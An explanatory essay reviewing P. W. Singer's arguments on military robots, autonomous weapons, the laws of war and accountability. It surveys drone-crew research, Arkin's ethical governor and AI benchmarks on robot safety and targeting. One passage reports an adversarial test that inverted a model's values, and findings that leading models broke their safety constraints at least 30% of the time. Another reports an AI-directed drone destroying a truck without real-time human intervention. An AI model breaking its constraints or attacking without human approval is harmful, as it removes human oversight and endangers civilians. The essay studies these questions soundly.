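# P. W. Singer on military robots, the laws of war and accountability

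## What did Singer see in military robots in 2009?

Military robots are machines that armed forces use to scout, clear bombs and sometimes kill, with no person on board. Peter Warren Singer, an American scholar of war, was one of the first to write about them for a wide public. In 2009 he worked at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He is now a senior fellow at New America, another think tank, and a professor of practice at Arizona State University, according to *About P.W. Singer* on his website. His first two books dealt with private military companies and child soldiers, and American Scientist (2009) credited him with a knack for spotting changes in warfare early.

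Singer's third book, *Wired for War*, came out in January 2009. Its premise was that robotics was the most important weapons development since the atomic bomb. Singer adapted part of it into an essay, *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (2009), which ran in the journal The New Atlantis and on the Brookings website. The essay is his fullest account of how robots might affect the rules of war.

### The terms

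The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit how armed forces may fight and whom they may harm. The Geneva Conventions, for example, forbid killing prisoners. Two of these rules matter most for robots. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and to aim only at the fighters and military objects. A gunner may fire at a tank but not at the bus behind it. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Flattening a full apartment block to kill one sentry would break that rule, even though the sentry is a lawful target.

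An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. An example would be a drone that patrolled a valley and bombed whatever its software identified as a tank. When a weapon has a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. For example, the crew of a Predator, the American drone that became famous in Afghanistan, watched the target on video and decided whether to fire.

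### Twelve thousand robots, almost all with operators

By Singer's count, US forces had no robots on the ground when they invaded Iraq in 2003. They had 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 by the end of 2005 and about 12,000, of nearly two dozen types, by the end of 2008. The US military also owned 5,331 drones by 2008, almost double its number of manned fighter planes. Its fleet of Ravens, four-pound drones that soldiers launch by throwing them, grew from 25 to 800 in the first two years of the Iraq war. Forty-three countries had military robotics programmes.

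Most of these machines did not shoot at anyone. The best-known ground robots, the PackBot and the Talon, had cameras and a gripping arm, and bomb squads drove them up to roadside bombs so that no soldier had to walk there. The Raven also carried cameras. The main exception was the Predator, which the CIA and the Air Force armed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the first year, Predators hit some 115 targets in Afghanistan on their own. Soldiers in one unit also improvised an armed ground robot by fixing Claymore mines to a $5,000 scouting robot, which they sent down alleys where they suspected an ambush.

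Singer described SWORDS as the first armed robot designed to roam the battlefield. It was a Talon with a gun mount in place of the gripper, and it could carry anything from a rifle to an antitank rocket launcher. It had very little intelligence. An operator within a mile or two steered it and fired its weapon by radio or fibre-optic cable, while watching through five cameras. The Global Hawk came closest to running itself, but its job was to take pictures. It was a large spy plane that took off at the click of a mouse and flew its mission from satellite coordinates.

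The growth in Singer's figures was therefore in remotely operated machines, most of them unarmed. When a robot did kill, a person had decided to fire, and a court could ask that person why. Existing law could handle such cases roughly as it handles those involving a rifle or a bomber. Singer accepted this, and his legal argument was about future weapons that would fire without a person deciding to. He had some grounds for expecting them. The makers of the Gladiator, an armed prototype for the Marine Corps about the size of a golf cart, planned software upgrades that would take it from remote control to full autonomy. In a talk about the book at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Singer reported finding four Pentagon research projects on aspects of armed autonomous systems.

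### Why robots might kill fewer of the wrong people

Singer saw promise in the technology. He observed that many wartime atrocities are mistakes, closer to manslaughter than to murder, and that better machines might prevent some of them.

Singer's main example was NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo. A pilot looking for Serbian military targets had to fly over the suspected position, put the plane on autopilot and write down the coordinates with a grease pencil. The pilot then radioed them to base, where planners tried to work out whether too many civilians were nearby. If they approved the strike, a different plane usually carried it out, and by the time it arrived the target might have moved or civilians might have walked into the area. NATO also didn't want to lose any pilots, so it kept its planes above fifteen thousand feet, out of reach of enemy fire. Singer says that from that height its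 pilots bombed a convoy of refugees they had mistaken for a column of Serbian tanks. A drone could have flown lower, because no pilot would have died if it was shot down, and it could have sent live video to the people making the decision.

He made a similar case about fighting indoors. Soldiers who burst into a dark room have a fraction of a second to work out who is an enemy, and they tend to shoot first because waiting may get them killed. A robot can enter the room and fire only at someone who has already fired, because the worst outcome for its owners is a broken robot.

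Having more time to assess a target also helps in air strikes. Marc Garlasco of Human Rights Watch, an organisation that often investigates unlawful air strikes, told Singer that Israeli drones over Lebanon in 2006 were the most discriminating weapons he had seen in his career. The drones could circle a possible target for minutes or hours, while a jet pilot had only seconds.

These are good arguments for taking the soldier out of danger and giving the person who decides a better view, but much weaker ones for letting the robot decide. In the Kosovo case, everything that would have helped (the lower flight, the camera, the live link to base) works with a human in the loop. The room-clearing case comes closer to supporting autonomy, since a robot that returns fire by itself would be quicker than one waiting for an operator. But it depends on the robot being able to tell who fired, in the dark,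 with several people in the room.

### Why distance might make killing easier

But Singer also raised an old worry about distance. The Army psychologist Dave Grossman argued in *On Killing* (1995) that the further people are from their victims, the more easily they kill and the likelier abuses become. The military historian John Keegan described "the impersonalization of battle", a process that runs from the bow and arrow to the bomber. Singer thought drones took this process a step further. A bomber pilot over enemy territory shares some danger with the people below, while a Predator pilot may be seven thousand miles away and shares none. Singer feared that some operators would become too calm about killing. One young pilot told him that taking out enemy troops from afar was "like a video game".

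Singer also worried about voters' distance from war. If a war puts few of a country's own soldiers at risk, the public has less reason to object to starting or continuing it. Nearly everyone he interviewed shared this view, including a special operations officer who was putting people in Guantanamo and a human rights activist who was trying to close it.

Some of Singer's evidence is in tension with the idea that remote fighting numbs crews. The cameras that make drones precise also show the victim up close. A soldier praising SWORDS told Singer that through its cameras "you can see the expression on his face". In the Carnegie Council talk, moments before quoting the pilot on video games, Singer said that drone crews had higher rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than many units physically in Iraq. Some operators may go numb while others fall ill, but we would not expect unusually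 high rates of trauma if the job mostly numbed people.

### What later studies of drone crews found

Researchers have since measured the trauma and, on the whole, found lower rates than Singer's remark suggests. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, ran an anonymous web survey that 1,084 operators completed. Forty-seven of them, or 4.3%, reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD, compared with the 10–18% the paper gives for military personnel returning from deployment. About half of the operators invited took part, and nobody knows whether the other half had more or fewer symptoms.

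Army data show a similar pattern. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, examined the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers who served between 2012 and 2014, including 2,856 who had worked as drone operators. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the other soldiers. After adjustment for age, combat experience and other differences, the operators' risk of a diagnosis was 34% lower. However, they were also 35% less likely to have taken a PTSD screening test, and among soldiers who did take it, operators scored about the same as the others after similar adjustments. Some of the gap in diagnoses may therefore be due to operators being screened less often.

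Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared 12 mental health outcomes in the records of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft, and found the two groups much alike, as Psychiatric News reported in *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (2013). Medical records probably understate the problem for both groups, since a pilot with a diagnosis can lose the right to fly. Fewer than 1% of Air Force drone operators have PTSD according to medical records, but Chappelle and colleagues found a rate of 4.3% in an anonymous survey. But in Air Force records from 2003 to 2019, the non-pilot members of drone crews, who work the cameras and handle the intelligence, had a rate of PTSD diagnoses about a third higher than people in other Air Force jobs.

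Singer's comment on the Otto and Webber study was more careful than his 2009 remark. Reason's *Military Frets Over Drone Pilot PTSD* (2013) quotes him as saying that the work "has tough consequences for those crews", which the evidence supports. In the quotation, he does not compare the crews with troops in Iraq.

None of this settles whether distance makes killing easier. A low rate of PTSD could mean that the crews had gone numb, or only that they were safe from being shot. Evidence about how crews react to strikes is more relevant. Joseph Campo, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, spent a year interviewing drone pilots. About 74% reported an emotional response, and all of them rejected the comparison with a game, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Playing Around*. Campo also found 22 cases in which pilots had permission to fire but held back because they thought the strike was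 unnecessary or would do too much collateral damage, as C4ISRNET (2015) reported. Those cases are the best evidence here against Singer's fear, since they concern what pilots did when they could fire. They would be stronger evidence if it were known how often pilots in cockpits hold back. The interviewees were also serving airmen, with obvious reasons to tell a fellow officer that they took the job seriously.

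More recent work has examined moral injury, the lasting distress of people who have done or witnessed something that violates their own sense of right and wrong. In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 370 people who work with remotely piloted aircraft on 16 kinds of combat event that a person might see on a screen. Moral injury was most closely tied to events that involved non-combatants and events that left the viewer feeling responsible. These are correlations, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that viewers stop seeing people on a screen as people. *The Distance Paradox*, an article published by Britain's Royal Air Force, offers an explanation. For most of history physical and psychological distance grew together, but the video feed of the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, makes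 the target human again to a crew on another continent.

On balance, Grossman's rule seems to fit drone crews badly, at least the narrow group who watch their targets for a long time through good cameras. In December 2025 the US Congress was about to pass a defence bill ordering the Pentagon to study the mental health of drone operators and analysts. But a drone specialist said in *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (DefenseScoop, 2025) that the study was unlikely to cover short-range fighting of the kind seen in Ukraine, because American forces have so little experience of it.

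The presence of a person watching seems to restrain drone crews, and an autonomous weapon would remove that person. Singer saw both a benefit and a danger in this. Rage and revenge lie behind many war crimes, and a robot does not avenge a dead friend. But he told the Carnegie Council that to a robot, a grandmother in a wheelchair is "just the same as a T-80 tank", since both are strings of ones and zeroes.

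### His three claims about the law

Singer argued that the rules of war cannot simply be programmed into a machine, because even identifying an enemy takes judgement. He also argued that the people who design, build, command and operate robots must remain answerable for what the robots do. Finally, he argued that the law had fallen behind. As he read it in 2009, it did not address whether an autonomous robot may carry lethal weapons at all, while both policymakers and engineers were already moving humans out of the loop.

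## Can the laws of war, or Asimov's laws, be built into a robot?

In his 2009 essay, Singer begins his case against programming the rules of war into robots by imagining an autonomous weapon that seems to follow them. Before firing, the robot checks whether its target is a Soviet-made T-80 tank, whether the target is in a zone where commanders have authorised firing, and whether any friendly troops or civilians are within 200 metres. If the target is a T-80 in an authorised zone and no friendly troops or civilians are that close, the robot fires without human approval. If it detects civilians, its programming might require it to call a human.

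The list is fairly cautious. Proportionality allows some civilian harm, but this robot is not allowed to cause any on its own authority, so it never has to weigh civilian lives against a tank. A T-80 is also about the easiest target there is, since it is large, has a distinctive shape and has no civilian use. A machine with this list might do well in a tank battle in an empty desert.

Singer objects that even with flawless software and hardware, something has to decide whether a person or object is a candidate for the list before the list starts, and he called that "a judgment call". Insurgents don't drive T-80 tanks, and they may hide behind a child or be planning an attack that they have not yet carried out. For them the list would have to open with the question "Is this man an enemy?", which no sensor measures.

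Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, has since made a similar argument from experience. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that soldiers work out which by reading intent and context. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse a sensor. But the incident behind his title complicates his case. In August 2009 his snipers, his machine-gun team and the radio intercepts all indicated the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome. His story is good evidence for giving officers such software, but it doesn't show that a machine would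 have judged worse than he did.

### The gunman and the child with the spray paint

Singer's hardest cases come from two later texts. One, in *The Ethics Of Killer Apps*, is a Ranger's account of a gunman in Somalia who fired an AK-47 propped between the legs of two kneeling women while four children sat on his back.

Under the principle of distinction, the Ranger may aim at the gunman, who is a fighter, but not at the women and children. Under proportionality, he must also judge whether as many as six civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the gain from stopping one gunman. The law doesn't specify how many deaths a given gain can justify, so the judgment depends on circumstances, such as whether the gunman has pinned down a unit with wounded men or the Ranger can simply step behind a wall. Lawyers also disagree about whether people who volunteer as shields lose any of their protection,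 and the Ranger could hardly tell whether these people had volunteered.

Singer gives other cases like this. In Kosovo, women and children sat on the outside of a tank whose crew was driving people of another ethnic group out of a town. Firing at the tank would probably kill the women and children, but holding fire would let the crew continue. In Lebanon, he writes, Hezbollah blackmailed civilians into launching rockets from their farms at Israeli cities. A farmer who launches a rocket under threat of death is attacking a city, but he is also a victim. These cases support Singer's conclusion that the Geneva Conventions cannot be reduced to computer code.

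*Interview with Peter W. Singer* (2012), in the Red Cross's journal, recounts a conversation Singer had with a group of US Marines about a ground robot with a machine gun. He suggested that the most effective weapon against it was a six-year-old with a can of spray paint. If the child walks up and starts painting over the cameras, the robot must either shoot a small child who is technically unarmed or lose its sight. One Marine proposed adding a Taser. Singer replied that the army would then be spending millions to counter a 50-cent can, and that a video of a robot tasering a six-year-old would still do great damage.

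This case is hypothetical. Hardly anyone thinks that an army may kill a child to save a camera, but the enemy knows this too and can exploit it. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general, used the word "lawfare" for deliberately breaking the rules that separate soldiers from civilians in order to gain an advantage from the other side's obedience. The more predictably a robot obeys a rule, the easier the robot is to exploit. A human sentry is harder to beat this way, mainly because he can take the can away from the child.

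But both of Singer's points also apply to people. The Ranger in Somalia had no better law to consult than a robot would have. The hard cases therefore refute the claim that software will remove the dilemmas of war, but not the weaker claim that it might handle them less badly than soldiers do.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made that more modest claim. He proposed an "ethical governor", a layer of software that would block a robot's unlawful attacks. The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe limits. In 2009 Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype and ran it on a simulated drone.

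The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out. It turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital", and checks them against two sets of rules. The first set contains prohibitions, drawn from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and the governor blocks any attack that would breach one. The second contains obligations, such as attacking enemy convoys, which come only from the orders. The drone holds its fire unless at least one obligation applies.

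An attack that passes both checks still has to be proportionate. Each target has a military importance rating from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 permits no collateral damage, 2 permits a low level, 3 or 4 a medium level, and 5 a high level. The program searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm. If every combination exceeds the limit, the drone doesn't fire.

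In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor permitted the strike after finding a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi.

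The taxi example shows that proportionality can be coded, in that a program can return an answer. But the answer came from a table of values the researchers made up for the demonstration. For a real weapon, someone would have to choose those values, and so decide in advance how many bystander deaths would be acceptable in an attack on a convoy.

Singer dismissed the governor as "vaporware" that existed only as a design, and in 2012 he said it "literally does not exist". That was too strong, because the prototype ran. But he was right that nobody had a governor that could work on a battlefield. Arkin's team openly assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty. That assumption covers the judgment that Singer said comes before the checklist.

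Arkin answers such doubts by comparing robots with people. "We want to do better than people, to ultimately save more lives," he said, in a remark Singer quotes. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin considers it safe to assume that humanity will go on waging war, so the fair comparison is with the soldiers who would otherwise fight. This seems to us the right test. A robot facing the Somali gunman would only need to decide at least as well as a frightened Ranger. But we can't tell whether robots would pass this test from a simulation that takes identification for granted. Identification is the step at which the NATO pilots who bombed refugees in Kosovo went wrong.

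DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is now paying for ways to measure this. Its *ASIMOV* programme aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts. With DARPA funding, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a score in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A score of 0 means a planned use is illegal, 1 means it barely meets the law as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean it does better. They add letters for conduct beyond what the law demands, since shooting an armed child may be lawful self-defence but should still be avoided if there is another way. Their worked example is the earlier convoy scenario, which includes a hospital and a taxi.

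### Asimov's Three Laws

Many people who discuss robot ethics start from science fiction instead. Singer (2009), in *The 3 Laws May Not Be Enough To Guide Robot Warriors*, said that every roboticist knows Isaac Asimov's Three Laws by heart. One group of human rights experts even cited *Blade Runner* and *RoboCop* to him with the same weight as the Geneva Conventions. Asimov, an American novelist, introduced the laws in a 1942 story:

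1. A robot must not harm a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Singer (May 2009) raised three objections to Asimov's laws in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*. One was that the laws are fiction, invented to drive plots that are usually about robots that follow the laws and still go astray. In one story, robots commit genocide while obeying the laws because their definition of "human" covers only a certain group of people.

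A rule can be good even if a novelist wrote it, and stories need things to go wrong. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) found that, in questions drawn from science fiction, the decisions of the fictional robots and AIs matched human preferences only 21.2% of the time, while a real language model's judgments matched them 79.4% of the time, or 95.8% with a set of written rules. Fiction is therefore a poor forecast of how machines will behave. But the genocide story raises the same serious problem as the T-80 list, which is that a rule about humans or enemies is only as good as the decision about who counts as one.

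### Rules in plain English

Singer next objected that nobody could put the laws into a machine. Rodney Brooks of iRobot, the maker of the PackBot, told him so. The roboticist Daniel Wilson complained that the laws are in English and asked, "How the heck do you program that?"

This complaint was fair in 2009 but is now out of date. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote it from Singer's book in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and answer that AI models can now take rules in ordinary language. The team, at Google DeepMind, calls such a set of rules a constitution. An engineer puts the constitution before a request to the model, which then uses a picture and a description of the scene to judge whether an instruction breaks the rules.

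The team tested this on its ASIMOV Benchmark, which is unrelated to DARPA's programme of the same name. The questions are about everyday safety, such as whether to leave a kitchen with the stove on. The score is how often the model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable. In an adversarial version, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still obey its constitution. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model.

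| Rules given to the model | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of automatic amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best machine-written constitution (128 lines) | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal use the Three Laws added only 1.5 percentage points, so the model already had most of its good judgment without them. On questions based on hospital injury reports, they made the same model slightly worse. Rules helped much more when the model's values had been inverted, and long, specific rules generally helped most. The comparison somewhat overstates the rules' benefit, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. The best constitution ran to about 300,000 characters, far more than most people would read before approving it.

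Singer's 2012 remark that AI could not effectively tell an apple from a tomato is also out of date. In a live video test, Sermanet and colleagues' system classified cutting a banana with a knife as acceptable and using the knife on a hand as unacceptable. In another trial, it would not allow anyone to cut the banana because its constitution protected fragile items. The team concludes that no constitution can be perfect and that interpreting one always requires common sense.

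So engineers can give a robot Asimov's laws, but they can't yet count on it to keep them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced a harder version of the benchmark, found that how well models understood safety depended on whether they received a situation as text or in another form. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, every leading model in that work, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke its safety constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider its robot body, physics and images together. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

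### Testing models on the laws of war

Researchers have also begun to test language models on targeting. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The scenarios include human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 made lawful recommendations 92.0% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and compressing one of them to save memory cut its score to 7.5%. The small models matter because a weapon that has lost its radio link can only use a model it carries on board.

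The leading models did much better than Singer's writing would have led us to expect, but their mistakes fit his argument in one respect. The models that most often failed to mention a legal constraint also broke it most often, which suggests that noticing the problem was harder than applying the rule. The models were also given a written description of each scene, while a robot would have to work out for itself that the building ahead was a hospital.

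Three experts in military law turned principles such as proportionality into checklists, and three of the nine AI models being tested then used the checklists to mark the answers. A score of 92% therefore means agreement with a checklist, and Singer disputes that a checklist can capture proportionality. No soldiers took the test, so the results can't show whether any model meets Arkin's standard.

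*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts strikes on purely civilian targets as apparent breaches of distinction. It counts strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses separately, because a high number there shows only that someone needs to weigh proportionality carefully. This seems more honest than a single score, but it doesn't settle whether those strikes were proportionate.

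### What armies want from a robot

The objection that Singer considered most important is that armies wouldn't want robots to follow Asimov's laws, even if programmers could build them in. Armies buy armed robots to harm people, so they have no use for a law against it. They also don't want a robot that takes orders from any human, including Osama bin Laden. And they often send robots on dangerous missions because they are willing to lose them, so an instinct for survival would make the robots less useful.

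Singer is right that the First Law cannot be adapted for a weapon, but his objections to the other two are weaker. An army could add a few words to the Second Law so that a robot obeys only authorised people. The Third Law already puts orders ahead of self-preservation, so a robot that followed it would still drive up to a bomb when told to.

A model that can follow Asimov's laws in English can also follow an attack order in English, so progress in AI does not weaken the main point. Scout AI (2026), a Californian company, released a video in which a commander states an objective in ordinary language and an AI model directs a ground vehicle and several drones to carry it out. TechSpot reported that the vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck without real-time human intervention.

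This objection rules out Asimov's laws, but not written rules in general. The laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy fighters, so an army could in principle build those laws into its robots instead. The army would decide whether to do so and how strictly to write the rules.

### The people behind the machines

In 2009 Singer similarly suspected that a moral machine might be a contradiction in terms, since morality involves intent as well as action. He thought the more urgent questions were about people: what engineers should refuse to build, whose money they should refuse, and who should be allowed to buy the result. In 2010 he wrote that a young doctor with an ethical problem could consult a professional code, but a young roboticist had none. He contrasted robotics with the Human Genome Project, which set aside 5% of its annual budget for the ethical, legal and social implications of its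 work.

Singer's most striking evidence is a survey of 25 leading stakeholders in robotics, selected by the industry's trade association. When asked whether they foresaw "any social, ethical, or moral problems" from the continued development of unmanned systems, 60% said no. That is 15 people if everyone replied, and the survey dates from October 2009, so it doesn't show what roboticists in general believed then, let alone now. But the respondents had influence over what the industry built, and US forces had already been killing people with armed drones for eight years.

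Singer thought indifference was only part of the reason for this. One robotics professor told him that discussing ethics required a philosopher's hat, "which I don't have". Money also mattered. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, described how colleagues drifted into weapons work one grant at a time. A researcher starts with a harmless project. At the first renewal, the funder asks for a military example in the proposal. At the next, it asks for an application that the military needs, and later it asks for regular visits to commanders. After a decade or two, Kuipers said, the researcher looks back on his younger self as naïve.

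## Who answers when a robot kills the wrong people?

In his 2009 essay, Singer discusses accountability using a case that involved no robot. On 17 April 2002, an American F-16 pilot flying over Afghanistan at 23,000 feet mistook flashes below for enemy fire and dropped a 500-pound bomb without permission. The flashes came from Canadian troops on a night exercise, and the bomb killed four of them and wounded eight. The pilot blamed the "fog of war", but the Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty. Singer believed that "traditional accountability can be ensured" as long as a human is in the loop.

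In this case, blame was easy to assign. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* (2004), the flight leader had warned the pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, to make sure the troops were not friendly. An air controller had told Schmidt to stand by and later to hold fire. Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson, who decided the case, called the bombing "willful misconduct".

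The penalty was light, however. Schmidt received a written reprimand, lost $5,672 in pay (about a month's worth) and could no longer fly Air Force aircraft, but he stayed in the Air National Guard. CBS News' *Reprimand, Fine For Fighter Pilot* reports that he originally faced charges of manslaughter and aggravated assault. Carlson did not send those charges to trial, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot referred to court-martial*. Schmidt was due to be court-martialled for dereliction alone, but he asked instead for a hearing before Carlson, which lasted an hour.

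Other people may have shared the blame. Schmidt said his superiors never told him that Canadians would be firing live ammunition near Kandahar airport that night. The flight leader, Major William Umbach, got a letter of reprimand for leadership failures, and Carlson said he would recommend granting Umbach's request to retire, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF won't court-martial F-16 pilots*. Having a human in the loop gave investigators someone to question, but it did not lead to a trial or to a punishment that most people would think fitting for four deaths.

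### Taking the pilot out

Singer quotes a US Navy officer who asked who would be accountable if an autonomous aircraft had bombed the same Canadians. The officer suggested the civilian programmers who wrote the faulty targeting software, the squadron's commander, the senior commander who authorised the aircraft's use, or all of them.

Everyone who might be blamed would have an excuse. The programmers did not choose to attack anyone, and hundreds of people may have worked on the code. The squadron commander sent out an aircraft that had passed its tests. The senior commander may have approved the aircraft months earlier and known nothing about that night's flight. Even if all of them were blamed, a court would still need to establish what each person did wrong.

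Singer began with the programmers. He wrote that if a programmer's mistake destroys a village, the state should prosecute the programmer. A fine would not be enough, because the employer's insurance company would pay it. In *Wired for War* he started from product liability. If a design flaw made a robot vacuum cleaner suck up infants, the people responsible for the flaw would be liable. Singer thought the same principle should apply in war, with criminal penalties because the stakes are higher.

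Singer used the law on dogs as a model for holding commanders responsible. The owner of a pit bull doesn't control exactly what it does, but if it mauls a child, the owner may still face prosecution for abusing it, training it badly or leaving it where children were likely to get hurt. Singer would similarly hold a commander who deploys an autonomous robot responsible if the orders or programs the commander authorised contributed to a violation of the laws of war, or if a reasonable person could have guessed that sending the robot into that situation would cause harm.

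Singer also wanted a clear record of who had authority over a robot at each stage, from its designer and maker to the commander in the field. Investigators could use the record after a disaster. He hoped it would also help prevent disasters, since people who know they will have to answer for a machine may take more care with it.

The dog analogy is a good argument that a machine's independence does not excuse its owner. A commander can be at fault for releasing something unpredictable in a crowded town, even if nobody could have predicted which house it would hit. The proposal to prosecute programmers is harder to defend. Even carefully written software always has bugs, and Singer's example is a village destroyed "by mistake". It seems fair to prosecute a programmer who hid a known fault or skipped the tests, but not one who did competent work and missed something. It would also be odd to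 imprison that programmer when Schmidt, who had disregarded an instruction to hold fire, lost a month's pay.

### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, had already argued in a 2007 paper, *Killer Robots*, that when an autonomous weapon does wrong, there may be no one we can fairly blame. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. Sparrow reasoned that the more a machine makes its own choices, the less its programmers and commander can predict or control what it does, and so the less fair it is to blame them. We can't usefully blame the machine either, because nothing we do to it would count as punishment. Sparrow thought that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

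Human Rights Watch made a legal version of the argument in a 2015 report, *Mind the Gap*. It accepted that a commander who deliberately used a robot to massacre civilians would be guilty, but it was concerned about robots that kill civilians without anyone having planned it. Lawyers might then turn to command responsibility, which makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's war crime and failed to prevent or punish it. But a robot has no criminal intent, so it can't commit the crime that the doctrine requires, and a commander can't punish it. Victims could try to sue, but in the United States the military and its contractors have broad immunity.

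The main obstacle to Singer's scheme is the mental element of war crimes. Prosecutors normally have to show that the accused meant to attack civilians, though some courts have accepted recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk). A soldier who destroys a bus because he honestly believes it is a tank has usually committed no war crime. A programmer who overlooked a bug is even further from intending to kill anyone. Singer's test for commanders is whether a reasonable person could have guessed that harm would occur, which is a negligence standard and not normally enough to prove a war crime.

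The charges in Schmidt's case suggest a partial way round this. Involuntary manslaughter and dereliction of duty don't require intent to kill, so a military court could try a careless commander under its own country's law without calling the act a war crime. But civilian programmers would usually fall outside military law, and a government can choose not to prosecute its own officers.

### Does there have to be a gap?

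The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that people already escape punishment for honest mistakes in war. In his view, autonomous weapons would make accountability worse only if they caused more unpunished deaths than human soldiers do, and he expected them to misidentify fewer targets.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the existing accountability gap is real but objects to treating it as inevitable. The gap exists partly because the law was designed mainly to punish intended harm, and partly because governments have little will to pursue unintended harm. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of how an ordinary air strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels innocent. The person estimating casualties feels pushed by the commander, the commander trusts the estimate, and both can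 blame the intelligence.

Bo also thinks it is a mistake to compare human errors with machine errors, because armies mostly use people and AI together. People choose and label the training data, the software proposes targets, and other people approve them, so an error at one stage can cause an error at the next. Bo expects courts to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to ask whether developers and users could have foreseen the risk. This would bring the law closer to Singer's analogy of the dog owner. But Bo warns that if nobody can explain why a system chose a target, it may be impossible to prove who caused the deaths.

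Investigators may also blame the wrong person. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which investigators still concentrated on the pilot, even though automated systems had taken over more of the flying. An army could likewise punish the junior officer who clicked "approve" but not the people who chose the software and set the pace of work.

Bo's argument shows that states could avoid the gap by changing the law or how they apply it, but not that existing law closes it. Bo reports that as of May 2025 nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or any other AI targeting system. The deterrence Singer hopes for depends on designers and officers believing that someone will prosecute them, and so far they have had little reason to believe it.

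Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, goes further and argues that any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology itself. Filler says commanders shouldn't use a system if they can't reliably understand how it will behave, and are culpable if they do. This answers part of Sparrow's argument, because a person can be blamed for choosing to release an unpredictable weapon. Filler compares the commander to a ship's captain who loses command over a negligent collision that happened while the captain was asleep. But losing a command is a professional penalty, and Singer was asking for criminal penalties.

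Filler's point that "Traceability is not Accountability" also exposes a weakness in Singer's proposed record of authority. Logs can show what data a system used and which options it rejected, perhaps better than a frightened soldier's memory could. A perfect log may help a prosecutor, but it achieves little if no prosecutor sees it, because accountability requires a person to answer for the result.

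In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) doubts that legal compliance would be enough even then, because lawful acts aren't always ethical. An army could identify the person responsible for every decision and still kill more people than it should.

### Gospel and Lavender

In 2024, Singer returned to the question of accountability in Defense One's *The AI revolution is already here*, after reports about Gospel and Lavender, two systems that Israel used in Gaza. Both are decision-support systems, meaning software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides. Gospel marks buildings for attack. Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to Hamas, using data such as their phone use and WhatsApp groups. A third system, "Where's Daddy?", signals when a marked person has gone home, where a strike can kill them.

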